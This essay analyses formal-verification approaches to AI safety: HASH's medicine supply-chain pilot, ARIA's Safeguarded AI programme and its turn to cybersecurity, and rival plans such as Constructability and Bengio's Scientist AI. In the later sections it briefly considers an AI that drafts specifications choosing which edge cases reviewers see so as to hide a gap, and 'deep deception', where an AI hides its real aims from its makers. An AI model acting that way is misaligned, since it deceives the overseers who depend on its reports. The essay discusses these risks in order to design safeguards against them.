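HASH, a start-up that makes software for modelling organisations, led a supply-chain project called SAILS with computer scientists at the University of Oxford. HASH's report, *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, focuses on biological medicines, which often spoil if they get too warm. Some newer therapies are made from one patient's own cells, so there is no spare stock to send if a shipment fails.

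HASH began by interviewing people about how the work is done. *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025) reported more than 35 interviewees by the end of April. By the end of the year, the team had conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 people at more than 40 companies. If each interview took one working day to prepare, hold and write up, the interviews took about five person-months, slightly more than the seL4 team spent writing its abstract specification. The seL4 team finished with a specification of a whole kernel, while HASH had material for a library of supply-chain processes, which it then turned into mathematical models with the Oxford researchers.

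The team described six uses for safeguarded AI. HASH gives the safety rules in ordinary language, and some would be much easier to formalise than others.

| Use | One of the safety rules | What makes it hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a recipe from the laboratory to the factory | Stay within set limits on temperature, heating rate, pressure and stirring speed | Little, because the limits are already numbers |
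| Scheduling production | Do not improve one product's schedule at the expense of a more important product | Somebody has to rank the products |
| Keeping shipments cold | Never deliver a product that still needs checking after a temperature problem | A sensor may fail, and the product's tolerance for heat is an assumption |
| Managing suppliers | Leave no quality problem unaddressed | "Addressed" has no exact meaning, and suppliers may not share their data |
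| Planning factories 5 to 10 years ahead | Avoid a significant shortfall in supply | Nobody knows the demand that far ahead |
| Responding to shortages | Avoid disproportionate harm to any region or group of patients | People disagree about what is disproportionate |

For long-range planning, HASH accepts that the system could only estimate the probability of meeting the requirements under different assumptions. One requirement in the same passage shows how easily a rule can be misstated. It says that "significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required". HASH plainly meant the opposite, but a literal translation into a formal language would require the system to invest in unneeded supply.

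A full world model of the cold-shipment system would need the temperature on each leg of the journey, the possible interventions (such as sending the box by another route), the way the product degrades under different conditions, and the availability of replacement stock. The physics of a warming box is simple, and the model could resemble the thermostat's. But some of the other inputs are in separate companies' databases, and HASH reports that suppliers and other partners may be unable or unwilling to share them. HASH's rules also require the system to "always correctly detect" temperature problems. A proof could cover the software's response to the readings it receives, but it can't guarantee that a physical thermometer will detect every problem, since the thermometer may lose power or be at the wrong end of the box.

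HASH names access to usable data as the most consistent obstacle. Some factory machines store their data locally, where no other system can read it. The next obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Planners know which rules they can bend, how they weighed the risks last time and which forecasts are always too high in certain countries. They already correct their planning software by hand, for example when it treats demand during the COVID years as normal or doesn't yet account for a new tariff.

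HASH generated realistic artificial records to get around the lack of data. These are useful for building prototypes, but they contain only what their makers already believed about supply chains, so they cannot be used to test those beliefs. HASH says it still needs companies' private data to validate a system properly.

The report contains no proof certificate or safety bound for any of the six uses. HASH expected companies to start by combining their data, documenting their decisions, and using AI to monitor and predict, and to automate decisions last. In May 2026 HASH reported that it was developing and testing systems with companies, but it still described probabilistic proofs of safety as something it wanted to add to its platform. This progress was slower than AI's progress in mathematics over the same period, partly because the project set out to explore the field, and partly because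 work on supply chains requires suppliers' consent, unlike proving theorems.

### Joining models of different kinds

A model of a medicine's journey mixes several types of mathematics. A natural way to describe the boxes is a *Petri net*, which has places, such as the factory, the lorry and the clinic, and rules that move tokens between them. Each token stands for one box, so loading a box moves a token from the factory to the lorry. The lorry's temperature changes continuously, so it needs an equation, and breakdowns need probabilities. Engineers can write each part with existing tools, but combining the parts usually means writing special code, and a mistake in that code can invalidate a proof about the whole.

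ARIA has paid mathematicians to design languages that would make such combinations exact. It lists 22 theory projects, seven of them marked as closed, and wants them to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. Several of the projects use category theory, which studies how things combine and how one structure can represent another. In a *compositional* language, a fixed rule determines the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts and the way they connect. If an engineer replaces the model of the lorry, the models of the factory and the clinic still hold, and only the results that depend on the lorry need attention.

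Double categories, the subject of two of the projects, extend this to simplified models. A double category has one kind of arrow for connecting systems and another for relating systems to each other, such as a detailed model to a coarser one, with rules that make the two kinds compatible. Roughly, people can simplify the lorry and the factory separately, connect the simple versions, and know how the result relates to the detailed whole. For a gatekeeper, each simple model should allow everything the detailed one allows, so that a proof about the simple whole also holds for the detailed whole.

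The Topos Institute's CatColab applies some of this mathematics in a browser-based editor that several people can use at once. Users choose a notation, such as a database schema or a diagram of causes and effects, and use it to build a model whose structure has an exact meaning. HASH's Petrinaut is a similar browser-based tool for editing and simulating Petri nets. HASH also leads the area of ARIA's programme that studies how people and AI agents can write and check models together.

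If the mathematics works as intended, it should reduce some of the work that seL4 required, where a small change could break invariants all over the kernel. But it covers only the connections that somebody has declared. If the cold store and the lorry depot share an electricity supply and neither model includes it, the combined model will treat their failures as unrelated. Two companies may also count "units" when one means boxes and the other means doses. A modelling language can reject that connection if both companies have stated their units exactly, but they may not have.

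It is still unclear whether these tools save labour. ARIA's project pages describe the aims of the theory but include no measure of the hours saved. HASH says its AI-assisted software lets companies build "hyper-accurate" models quickly, but it gives no figures and has an interest in selling the software. A simple, fair test would have two groups of engineers model the same plant, one with the new languages and one with ordinary tools, and then update their models after the plant changes.

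### Drafting, measuring and agreeing

AI has made drafting faster. A language model can write a first description of a 2,000-line program without human help, although the Raft results show how bad that description may be. AI is also good at extracting numbers from documents, writing simulation code and putting equations into a formal notation when the answer is already in the text. It can easily produce several candidate models, too. If two of them predict different voltages only on cold evenings, the engineers know to take readings then.

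Checking a model against the real system can still take years. A column in Cell & Gene (2026) describes how a manufacturer could build trust in a *digital twin*, a simulation that runs alongside a real machine, in this case a bioreactor that grows a medicine in living cells. The simulation flags a batch that is falling behind and recommends, say, more nutrients. The manufacturer compares the forecast with what happens and gains confidence batch by batch. To be 95% sure that the simulation is wrong about fewer than one batch in 100, the manufacturer would need about 300 correct forecasts in a row. If a batch takes two weeks, that is more than 11 years for one bioreactor, or a little over one year for ten. AI could recommend better experiments, but the manufacturer would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

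How much AI shortens a whole project depends on how much of the project is spent writing models and code. In a 15-month pilot that spends five months on this, AI that did all the writing instantly would still leave ten months of interviews, measurement and negotiations over data. AI might shorten that work too. It could interview hundreds of planners at the same time, and HASH is studying how AI agents might help people put their knowledge into formal models. But the planners would still have to make time to answer, and some of what they know only comes out when something goes wrong.

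People have to decide some of the remaining questions, because there is no answer to discover. Suppose a shortage leaves enough of a medicine for either a large group of patients with moderate symptoms or a small group with severe ones. HASH's rule against disproportionate harm does not settle which group should receive it. An AI can simulate how each version of the rule would affect each group, so people can see the consequences before choosing one, instead of during a shortage. ARIA recognised the problem when it invited social scientists, lawyers and political scientists to study how the public could take part in governing such systems. But hospitals, regulators and patients' groups would have to accept the rule before anyone could write it as a specification, and they may want to change it once they have seen it applied.

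## ARIA's change of course, 2025 to 2026

ARIA planned the grid and supply-chain pilots as a first phase. In the second, a few teams would have used AI from elsewhere in the programme to build safeguarded products for their industries. Between November 2025 and May 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase, along with the machine-learning work that would have supplied the AI, and turned the programme towards cybersecurity.

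### The cancelled machine-learning award

In April 2025, ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning work, which it hoped would establish a "new, alternative pathway" to safe and transformative AI (ARIA, 2025). Up to five teams would spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and one non-profit would then receive £18m to adapt frontier models to the gatekeeper workflow. According to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants, the winner's work would include "world-modelling ML", which meant using machine learning to turn human knowledge into formal models. The award would therefore have paid for research on reducing the work needed to produce formal models as well as proofs.

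ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple recalled telling ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably select none of the applicants. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a single call, shortly before applications closed.

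Dalrymple no longer saw much value in a dedicated team because he expected many of the skills it would develop to appear "by default" in AI companies' general models. Over the previous 12 months, every frontier model had been more capable than he expected.

The £18m went to tooling. The 2024 tools were mainly for controlling physical systems, but Dalrymple now wanted them to be useful for verifying software and hardware and auditing groups of AI agents as well. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the tools, which would make their next models better at using them at no cost to ARIA.

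### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA dropped the second phase of physical applications in early 2026. It let the pilots finish as planned and considered extending a few. Nine teams ran the pilots, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA explained that it had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but that faster progress had since refuted its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is AI that people can use for harm as well as good.

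Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, then succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. Her thesis and a £20m call for cybersecurity projects followed in May 2026. The thesis uses the label TA2, which previously meant machine learning, to mean applications.

Dalrymple had already explained the new subject in November. If AI was going to change society sooner, the programme had to be useful sooner, and people learn much faster whether software works than whether a change to a power grid does. His favourite idea was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once communicated over dedicated wires, but they now use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

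AI was also making attacks easier. The call for proposals cites Anthropic's reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world took websites offline in October 2026 after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. In SOTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asked whether formal methods were ready for "a Y2K-scale effort", like the 1990s work to stop computers from misreading the year 2000.

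### The eight cybersecurity projects

By late November 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects with £22m. It had planned for three to six building teams and one team of attackers. ARIA describes the projects only in general terms. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices, and are meant to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware good enough for everyday use.

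The call requires a building team to write a specification and a threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do. The team then spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets the specification. An independent red team, which can watch the work throughout, has one week to break the component. In the eighth week the builders study the red team's report and choose a new target. They have to publish every specification and proof.

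Suitable targets include equipment that protects critical infrastructure, widely used software such as browsers and operating systems, and the systems that run AI models. Proof checkers are also suitable, because ARIA expects AI to search for proofs so persistently that it will find any flaw that lets a checker accept a false proof.

One illustration in the call, which may not be among the funded projects, is a private network that uses WireGuard, a system for encrypted connections between devices. A central program decides which devices may connect and sends each one the keys it needs. In simplified form, the specification is:

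for all devices d and p, d has the keys to reach p if and only if the policy allows d to reach p.

Without the "if", a program that connected nobody would pass. The statement has to stay true as people add devices, replace keys and change the policy, but it cannot be true at every moment. If an administrator withdraws a stolen laptop's access, the other devices will follow out-of-date instructions until new ones arrive, and a device that is switched off may keep them for weeks. The specification has to set an acceptable delay, and the call's threat model includes attackers who exploit such leftover access. The proof would also assume that the encryption is secure and that the system confirming people's identities is reliable, so it would still be valid if an attacker tricked that system into accepting him as an employee.

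Writing this specification takes care, but it doesn't require a theory of harm. "Allowed" means whatever the administrator's policy allows.

The sprints show how much ARIA is counting on AI. According to its call, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, slightly more than the seL4 team reported. At that rate, two to four people would verify only about 80 to 160 lines in six weeks. ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per sprint for computing, which comes to £1.4m over seven sprints, roughly half of a typical grant.

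Even perfect proofs would prevent only some attacks. By the call's estimate, purely technical attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that use methods such as phishing or compromised suppliers, which these proofs do not cover.

In late November ARIA's programme page listed no results from the eight projects, which are due to end by November 2027. In early December ARIA was still accepting proposals for more projects.

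The nearest thing to a result came from a university researcher in the US and her colleagues. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they built an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months, which at $200,000 per person-year would cost about $250,000, or 500 times as much. This comparison holds only if the two jobs were similar enough, and a protocol is much smaller than an operating system. The magazine also reports a warning from June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

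### Three failed assumptions

By May 2026 ARIA had given up three assumptions behind the 2024 design. AI had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, high-risk AI had become openly available, and Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Only the faster progress supports the bet that AI will make formal work take little effort.

Faster AI progress gives the programme for free some of what it had meant to pay for, because better models write better proofs and probably better drafts of specifications. But it also brings dangerous AI sooner, while cells in a bioreactor take as long to grow as before, so there is less time for work that depends on measurement or agreement.

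Even if certificates become easy to produce, a gatekeeper can limit harm only if people can't easily get equally powerful AI without one. A careful hospital might choose the certified system because it is cheap, but a criminal who can use an uncertified model has no reason to ask for a proof. ARIA named no particular model, but it compared its approach with general-purpose chatbots, so "openly available" probably covers paid services open to anyone as well as models that anyone can download.

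Cheaper formal work would have made an international agreement more attractive, but Dalrymple's own game shows why it would not have been enough. In his most favourable case, a player who chooses safe AI while the rival races gets 0.08, and a player who races too gets 0.28. Suppose that formal work cost nothing and safe AI earned as much as unconstrained AI. The cautious player's payoff would rise only to

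0.05 × 0.994 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10.

The first term is the 5% chance that the cautious player wins the race, and the second is the loser's share if the rival wins without a catastrophe. Racing would still have nearly three times the payoff. A player who expects the other to race will therefore race too, no matter how much a proof costs to produce.

Ammann responded by working on society's resilience instead. The plan in 2024 was to use proofs to restrain a powerful AI, whereas the cybersecurity projects use them to protect systems that somebody else's AI might attack. This brings the programme closer to Omohundro's aim of protecting infrastructure. It also has the advantage that an operator can install a verified component without waiting for a rival country to do the same.

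### What METR, Epoch and MirrorCode measure

ARIA's main evidence for the faster progress came from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimates how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put that length at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. METR later reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Ammann's thesis cites *Time Horizon 1.1*, but Dalrymple had made his decision two months earlier, using older METR data.

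The tasks mainly test software skills. A 50% success rate is also much more useful for proofs than for specifications. At that rate, ten independent attempts at a proof will all fail only about once in a thousand times, and otherwise the proof checker will identify one that worked. Ten attempts at a specification will produce about five correct ones, but no checker can identify them.

METR's measure also counts hours of skilled labour, which suits tasks that consist of reading, thinking and typing, including much of the drafting of a formal model. It is a poor guide to validating the model, because engineers may have to wait years for a sensor to fail.

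The thesis also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index is broader than METR's measure, so it is better evidence that AI is improving in general. But a benchmark needs answers that somebody can mark, so it can't measure how well an AI would work out what a hospital means by "disproportionate harm".

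Ammann uses the third piece of evidence differently, to show that AI writes code faster than people can verify it. In Epoch's MirrorCode experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without human help. Epoch estimated that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann cites the result to support her claim that AI agents write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, but her claim goes further than the result.

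Rebuilding a program is nearly the opposite of specifying one, because the original already determines everything the copy should do and nobody has to decide what the users want. The experiment also concerns coding, which was already a small part of the work. Writing the C code took less than 1% of the effort on seL4.

MirrorCode is more encouraging for models of software, because an AI that can reproduce a program's behaviour in new code may also be able to write a formal description that passes conformance tests like those in *SysMoBench*.

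### The aims of 2024 and 2026

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | An AI system's effects on the world, as a limit on the probability of harm | What AI produces, such as code, chip designs and control systems |
| Who supplies the AI | One secure institution that adapts frontier models | Any company whose models the teams can use |
| Whom it protects | Everyone, if companies and governments agree to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers | People who rely on the systems that operators choose to protect |
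| First demonstration | A physical domain, such as a power grid | Security-critical software and hardware |
| Evidence of success | Proven bounds and better performance than existing methods | Verified components that withstand a red team and that operators adopt |
| Deadline | Four years of funding, with no dates for the stages | November 2027 for the cybersecurity projects, end of 2027 for the programme |

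The theory has changed less than the planned applications. Ammann still wants a language that can express a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and she still describes controllers with a verified backup. She hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But in 2024 ARIA promised a demonstration in one such domain, whereas under the 2026 thesis other people would take on the most consequential applications after the programme ends.

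The new aims are easier to check. By the end of 2027, outsiders will be able to read the published specifications, see how well the components withstood attack, and count the operators that installed them. Nobody could have checked by then whether a gatekeeper had led to an international agreement that made the world safer.

### Trust, steering and time

The 2026 thesis is more explicit than the 2024 one about where the difficulty lies once proofs become easy to produce. Ammann writes that as proofs grow, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People then have to audit these with great care, because no later step will correct errors in them. She also wants guarantees that other parties can trust. For example, a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system the company actually runs.

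People who wrote proofs by hand, such as the seL4 team, spent years working with the specification and corrected it along the way. If AI writes the proof overnight, nobody gets that experience. ARIA therefore spends part of its tooling budget on software that shows reviewers the edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. Ammann hopes the software will let a small team supervise a much larger number of AI agents, but it has not yet done so.

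She also leaves open whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The question is less urgent for proofs, which a sound checker can verify, but it matters for everything else the AI does. A model that drafts the specification and also chooses which edge cases people see could leave out the one that would expose a gap. The new plan depends on whatever frontier models are available and has nothing like Dalrymple's 2024 limit on the drafting models, so reviewers need better protection from the AI than they did before.

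Dalrymple has become more pessimistic in public about the time available. DigiconAsia's *UK AI expert warns of accelerating safety risks* (2026) summarises a Guardian interview in which he forecast that AI could automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. He warned that companies might release powerful AI before safety science caught up, and urged governments not to assume that such AI would be reliable. He called for immediate measures such as monitoring and restrictions, because guarantees of perfect reliability might arrive too late.

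By METR's measure, AI reached the full-day mark earlier than expected. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. That estimate is for software tasks at a 50% success rate, which is well short of automating a researcher's day. The advice on guarantees matters more here, because Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI to provide them. If the summary is accurate, he now thinks governments can't count on guarantees being ready in time.

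### Adaptation or retreat

The decision to stop the machine-learning award looks sensible, because by October 2026 several companies were paying for skills that ARIA had planned to develop, and an £18m award would have added little. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic, which raised $120 million in one funding round in November 2025, had extended its system to C programs and chip designs. A US fusion laboratory said the system had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt.

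But the companies are investing in mathematics, code and chips, where a computer can check much of the result. The award would also have paid for AI that builds formal models of other parts of the world, and there is much less evidence that this skill is developing without dedicated funding. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even for software, somebody has to write the specification before the AI can prove anything.

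The move to cybersecurity is harder to judge. In its favour, the danger is immediate, the HACMS helicopter is a good precedent, and a red team can test the results within weeks. ARIA has also kept up its longer-term work, with 15 of its 22 theory projects still active in August 2026.

ARIA is now paying for the verified software that it turned away in 2024. Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, was head of DARPA's information office in June 2025 when she called formal methods for software "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption" (Daigle, 2025, *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*). A sceptic could reasonably say that ARIA has moved from a problem its critics thought unsolvable to one its chief executive already considered largely solved.

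That is a little unfair, because people had verified only small systems, at great expense, and doing it at scale would be new. Specifications are not always easy to write in this field either. According to ARIA's call, processors' behaviour is typically described only in prose manuals hundreds of pages long, and ambiguities come to light when two chips behave differently. Still, a processor's designer can settle ambiguities in its manual, whereas an epidemic has no manual or designer to consult.

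Stopping the award was therefore a reasonable adaptation. Moving the applications to cybersecurity was probably the better way to protect people by 2027, but it also moved the programme away from testing whether AI can make formal models of the physical world cheap. Ammann may open another funding call in 2027. If it covered physical systems, the teams would have less than a year before the programme ends, and the earlier pilots took 12 to 15 months without reaching a proof.

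## What happens to these plans if specification stays expensive

By late 2026 AI had made proofs easy to produce in mathematics and for small programs. It could also draft formal specifications and models easily, but people still had to find out which drafts were wrong. How much this checking hinders each plan depends on how much of the world the plan has to describe exactly.

| Plan | What needs an exact description | Who was to write it | By when | Position in late 2026 |
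|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture (2022 to 2023) | Every part of the world that matters for ending the acute risk period, and a list of prohibitions that would prevent a catastrophe | AI close to human level, with people reviewing every change | A consortium building the full system by 2029 | No prototype by about the start of 2025; ARIA took up a smaller version |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems (2023) | Software, chips, sensors and machines, and in the boldest examples harm to people | AI, with people in control of the specification | "Soon", with no year | Software tools and benchmarks; Tegmark's 2025 talk mentioned no physical devices |
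| Safeguarded AI (2024 design) | One domain at a time, such as a power grid, and a limit on the probability of harm there | AI of roughly human level, with experts auditing its drafts | Within four years of funding, with no dates for the stages | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work and the second phase of physical pilots, and is funding cybersecurity projects until November 2027 |

### How much cheap proof can save

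Suppose a verification project takes 100 units of effort by hand. Finding proofs takes 80 units, and building the model, writing the specification, checking both and keeping them current take the other 20. If AI reduces the effort of finding proofs by a factor of 100, the 80 units shrink to 0.8 but the other 20 remain. Total effort falls only by a factor of 4.8, and even if finding proofs took no effort, it would fall only by a factor of 5.

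| Effort by hand (proof + the rest) | What AI changes | New total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 + 20 | Proof falls 100-fold | 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 | 4.8-fold |
| 50 + 50 | Proof falls 100-fold | 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 | 2-fold |
| 80 + 20 | Proof falls 100-fold and the rest 10-fold | 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 | 36-fold |

Software starts close to the 80/20 split. About 20 of the roughly 25 person-years spent on seL4 went on proof. But the team also found hundreds of mistakes in its specifications while working on the proofs, so some of that time went on checking the specifications. If that checking took five person-years, proof made up only 60% of the work, and reducing the proof effort 100-fold would cut the total about 2.5-fold.

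Cutting the rest 10-fold is harder. If AI drafts everything, people check everything, and checking takes half as long as writing, the 20 units fall to 10 and the whole project becomes about 9 times cheaper. If people read only the drafts that an AI judge flags, the 20 units could fall to about 2.6, using the error rates in the earlier example where one draft in ten was wrong. The project would then be about 29 times cheaper, but people would accept one wrong specification in 40 without reading it. For software, careful teams can probably expect a 5-fold to 10-fold saving at present. The 36-fold case would require a reliable way to check specifications, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

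Physical systems look more like the 50/50 split, or worse. ARIA's pilots did not publish a breakdown of their effort, but interviews, measurements and negotiations over data took a lot of it, and none of the pilots reported a proof. If proof were only 20 units of effort out of 100, making it take 100 times less effort would reduce the total by only about a fifth. These units also leave out waiting time. A manufacturer that needs 300 batches to validate a model of its bioreactor will wait just as long however little effort the proof takes.

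### Three outcomes

The future cost of models and specifications depends on how much it costs to write and check them.

| Plan | Cheap to write and check | Cheap to write, costly to check | Costly to write and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Agency Architecture | The whole design, if AI companies hold back long enough to build it | Models of single domains, small enough for experts to audit in full | The separation of planning, acting and oversight, with no certificate |
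| Provably safe systems | Verified chips, locks and laboratory machines, where the physics is well understood | Verified software with short specifications | Proofs of standard properties that people have already defined |
| Safeguarded AI | The 2024 gatekeeper, one domain at a time | Security software, and controllers for equipment that engineers understand | The proof tools, and a few small components with handwritten specifications |

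Even if AI made specification easy, these plans would still face political obstacles. The Open Agency Architecture would need the major AI companies to pause, Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would need worldwide standards for dangerous machines, and gatekeeper plans would need rivals to trust each other not to race.

For software, AI already writes specifications easily, but people still have to check them. This need for checking does the least damage to the parts of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan that concern computers, because a person can read the rule that nobody gets in without valid credentials and AI can do the long proof. Safeguarded AI's security projects remain workable, and some of its physical ones could too, because an electrical engineer can audit a model of a cable much more easily than a model of the households it serves. The Open Agency Architecture is hurt most, because its model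 has to cover many fields at once and no existing standard lists the ways in which a civilisation could come to harm.

If writing specifications stays expensive as well, fewer systems will get one, but people can still write them by hand for the most important systems. The first draft of seL4's abstract specification took four person-months, or about $67,000 at $200,000 per person-year, which is little to spend on software that protects a power station. Spending more wouldn't solve the problem of specifying harm to people, because nobody knows how to write that definition.

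### Fewer specifications, used more often

Writing a specification once and using it for many systems reduces the effort per system. Memory safety, for example, means that a program only touches memory it is entitled to use. Experts can define this once for a programming language, and the definition then applies to every program in that language. Suppose the 20 units of non-proof effort serve 50 programs. Each program's share is 0.4 units, so with proof reduced to 0.8 units, each program takes 1.2 units instead of 20.8. The real saving would be smaller, because experts would still have to specify each program's assumptions about its surroundings. Specifications of cryptographic protocols can be reused in a similar way, since many companies build their own versions of the same published standard.

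An existing program can also serve as a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw, so nobody has to write down what the program is for. Defining "behave like" gets harder when the two programs have very different structures. The translation also preserves mistakes in what the program was written to do. If a payroll program underpays part-time staff, the Rust version will too, even though it has been proved to meet its specification.

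Another option is to guard a few critical boundaries and leave the rest unverified, as HACMS did when it isolated the helicopter's flight software from its camera. This can work even when some components have no formal specification. For example, engineers can define a collision, and so can state a safety rule for a whole car, even though nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. For AI, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest chips that run only in approved places, stop working after a set time, or can be controlled by a remote switch.

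ARIA's move to cybersecurity is an example of this fallback, except that the boundary now protects a system from other people's AI. Guarding a boundary works when the harm has to cross it in a form that people can define. For example, a drone has to start its motors before it can hit anybody. But a manipulative message leaves a chatbot through the same channel as a helpful one, so a guard would need a specification of manipulation to tell them apart.

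### Checking while the system runs

The backup controller in ARIA's 2024 design reduces how far ahead engineers have to model. On the invented street from the grid example, the voltage is safe as long as no more than 16 cars charge at once. Suppose the safety switches take ten seconds to work, and at most three more cars can start charging in that time. A simple monitor that stops charging as soon as it counts 13 cars will keep the street safe. A neural network can decide everything else, such as which car charges first, without engineers having to verify it. They need an exact description of the cable and of the next ten seconds, but no model of how people will use their cars over the next year.

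The street loses some capacity because it can seldom use its last three slots. Engineers also have to be right about the limit of three. If every charger in the street restarts at the same moment after a power cut, the monitor will act too late.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest authorising an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each proof is easier because it covers fewer steps, but renewal reduces the total risk from errors in the model only if people compare the model with new data and correct it between periods. Without such corrections, if the chance that the model is wrong is one in a million at each step, the risk is about 1 in 100,000 over a ten-step period and about 1 in 1,000 over 100 such periods, the same as for a single run of 1,000 steps.

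This fallback also works only where there is a safe resting state. A backup can stop a moving car, but there is no equivalent way to make things safe after an AI has released a microbe or published a persuasive lie.

### Accepting a weaker guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues want researchers to develop weak and strong methods side by side, so that the best available one is ready whenever AI becomes dangerous. One weaker method is to estimate the risk by sampling, which ARIA's revised thesis allowed.

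Sampling replaces only the proof, which AI has already made easy. It still needs a model to draw samples from and a specification to test them against, so it doesn't reduce the work that remains difficult. It remains useful for large neural networks, where even AI may be unable to find a proof.

Ammann describes a different kind of weakening for climate science, epidemiology and economics, where experts disagree about causes. She suggests that verification in these fields might aim for consistency instead of correctness. A computer could then report that a hospital plan and a vaccination plan assume different infection rates, without anyone first establishing the true rate. This requires less modelling, and governments could use it now. Two plans that assume the same wrong infection rate are still consistent, however, so the method can help people make better decisions but could not justify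 letting an AI act alone.

### Plain code without proofs

Some researchers would keep the readable software and give up the certificate. Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *Constructability*, argue that proofs about the real world are often unreliable because they need an extremely detailed model of it. They propose that language models write an AI system as ordinary code, submitting each improvement as a "pull request", a proposed change that reviewers can read, test and reject. People and other AI systems would check the code and try it in simulations. Only the finished, audited program would go into use, and the language models that wrote it would stay in the laboratory.

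Segerie and Gédéon point to Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Stockfish gained more than 700 Elo rating points while its code stayed about the same length. At that gap, the older version would score less than 2% on average against the newer one. Stockfish shows that people can improve a readable program far beyond human ability without the code growing out of control. But anyone can test a change to a chess program by having it play thousands of games, and most tasks can't be tested so easily.

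Segerie and Gédéon also built a small prototype to recognise one type of flower in photographs. Instead of training a single network on whole images, they combined small networks that looked for petals and for the disc at the centre of the flower. This system was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. A conventional deep-learning network scored 92%, so the readable system made three times as many mistakes. Such a small test is weak evidence of what a much more capable AI programmer could do. Segerie and Gédéon say the central uncertainty is whether systems need to be large neural networks to be general and perform like humans. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extract programs from networks depends on the same question.

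Constructability avoids the need for formal models and specifications, but people still have to check the code, and they have no proof checker to protect them from an untrusted author. Segerie and Gédéon assume, as a working hypothesis, that they can neglect "deep deception", in which an AI hides its real aims from its makers. They say the only way they know to prevent it in a general superhuman system is to write formal proofs inside giant simulations, as Dalrymple proposed. Their approach therefore suits narrow tools, such as a household robot that can load a dishwasher and has no code for anything dangerous. They rate a future of many such tools as very feasible and very safe, but unstable in the very long run because somebody may still build something more powerful.

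### Learned probabilities of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 framework paper, proposes replacing the audited world model with Scientist AI, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is developing Scientist AI. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero would start with open-source models and hoped to scale up with governments or other research institutions.

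Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. Software rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. A brochure's sentence "this drug is safe" becomes "the company's brochure claimed that this drug is safe". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs count as facts.
2. The network, called the Predictor, learns to assign probabilities to possible facts that would explain the data. Whether the drug is safe is an unknown that would help to explain the brochure, the regulator's letters and the hospital records.
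3. Training rewards the Predictor for fitting a fixed set of data and never for what happens after people act on its predictions. It therefore gets no direct encouragement to steer events.
4. Ordinary, auditable code surrounds the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, this code asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm is if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If the difference is too large, it withholds the answer.

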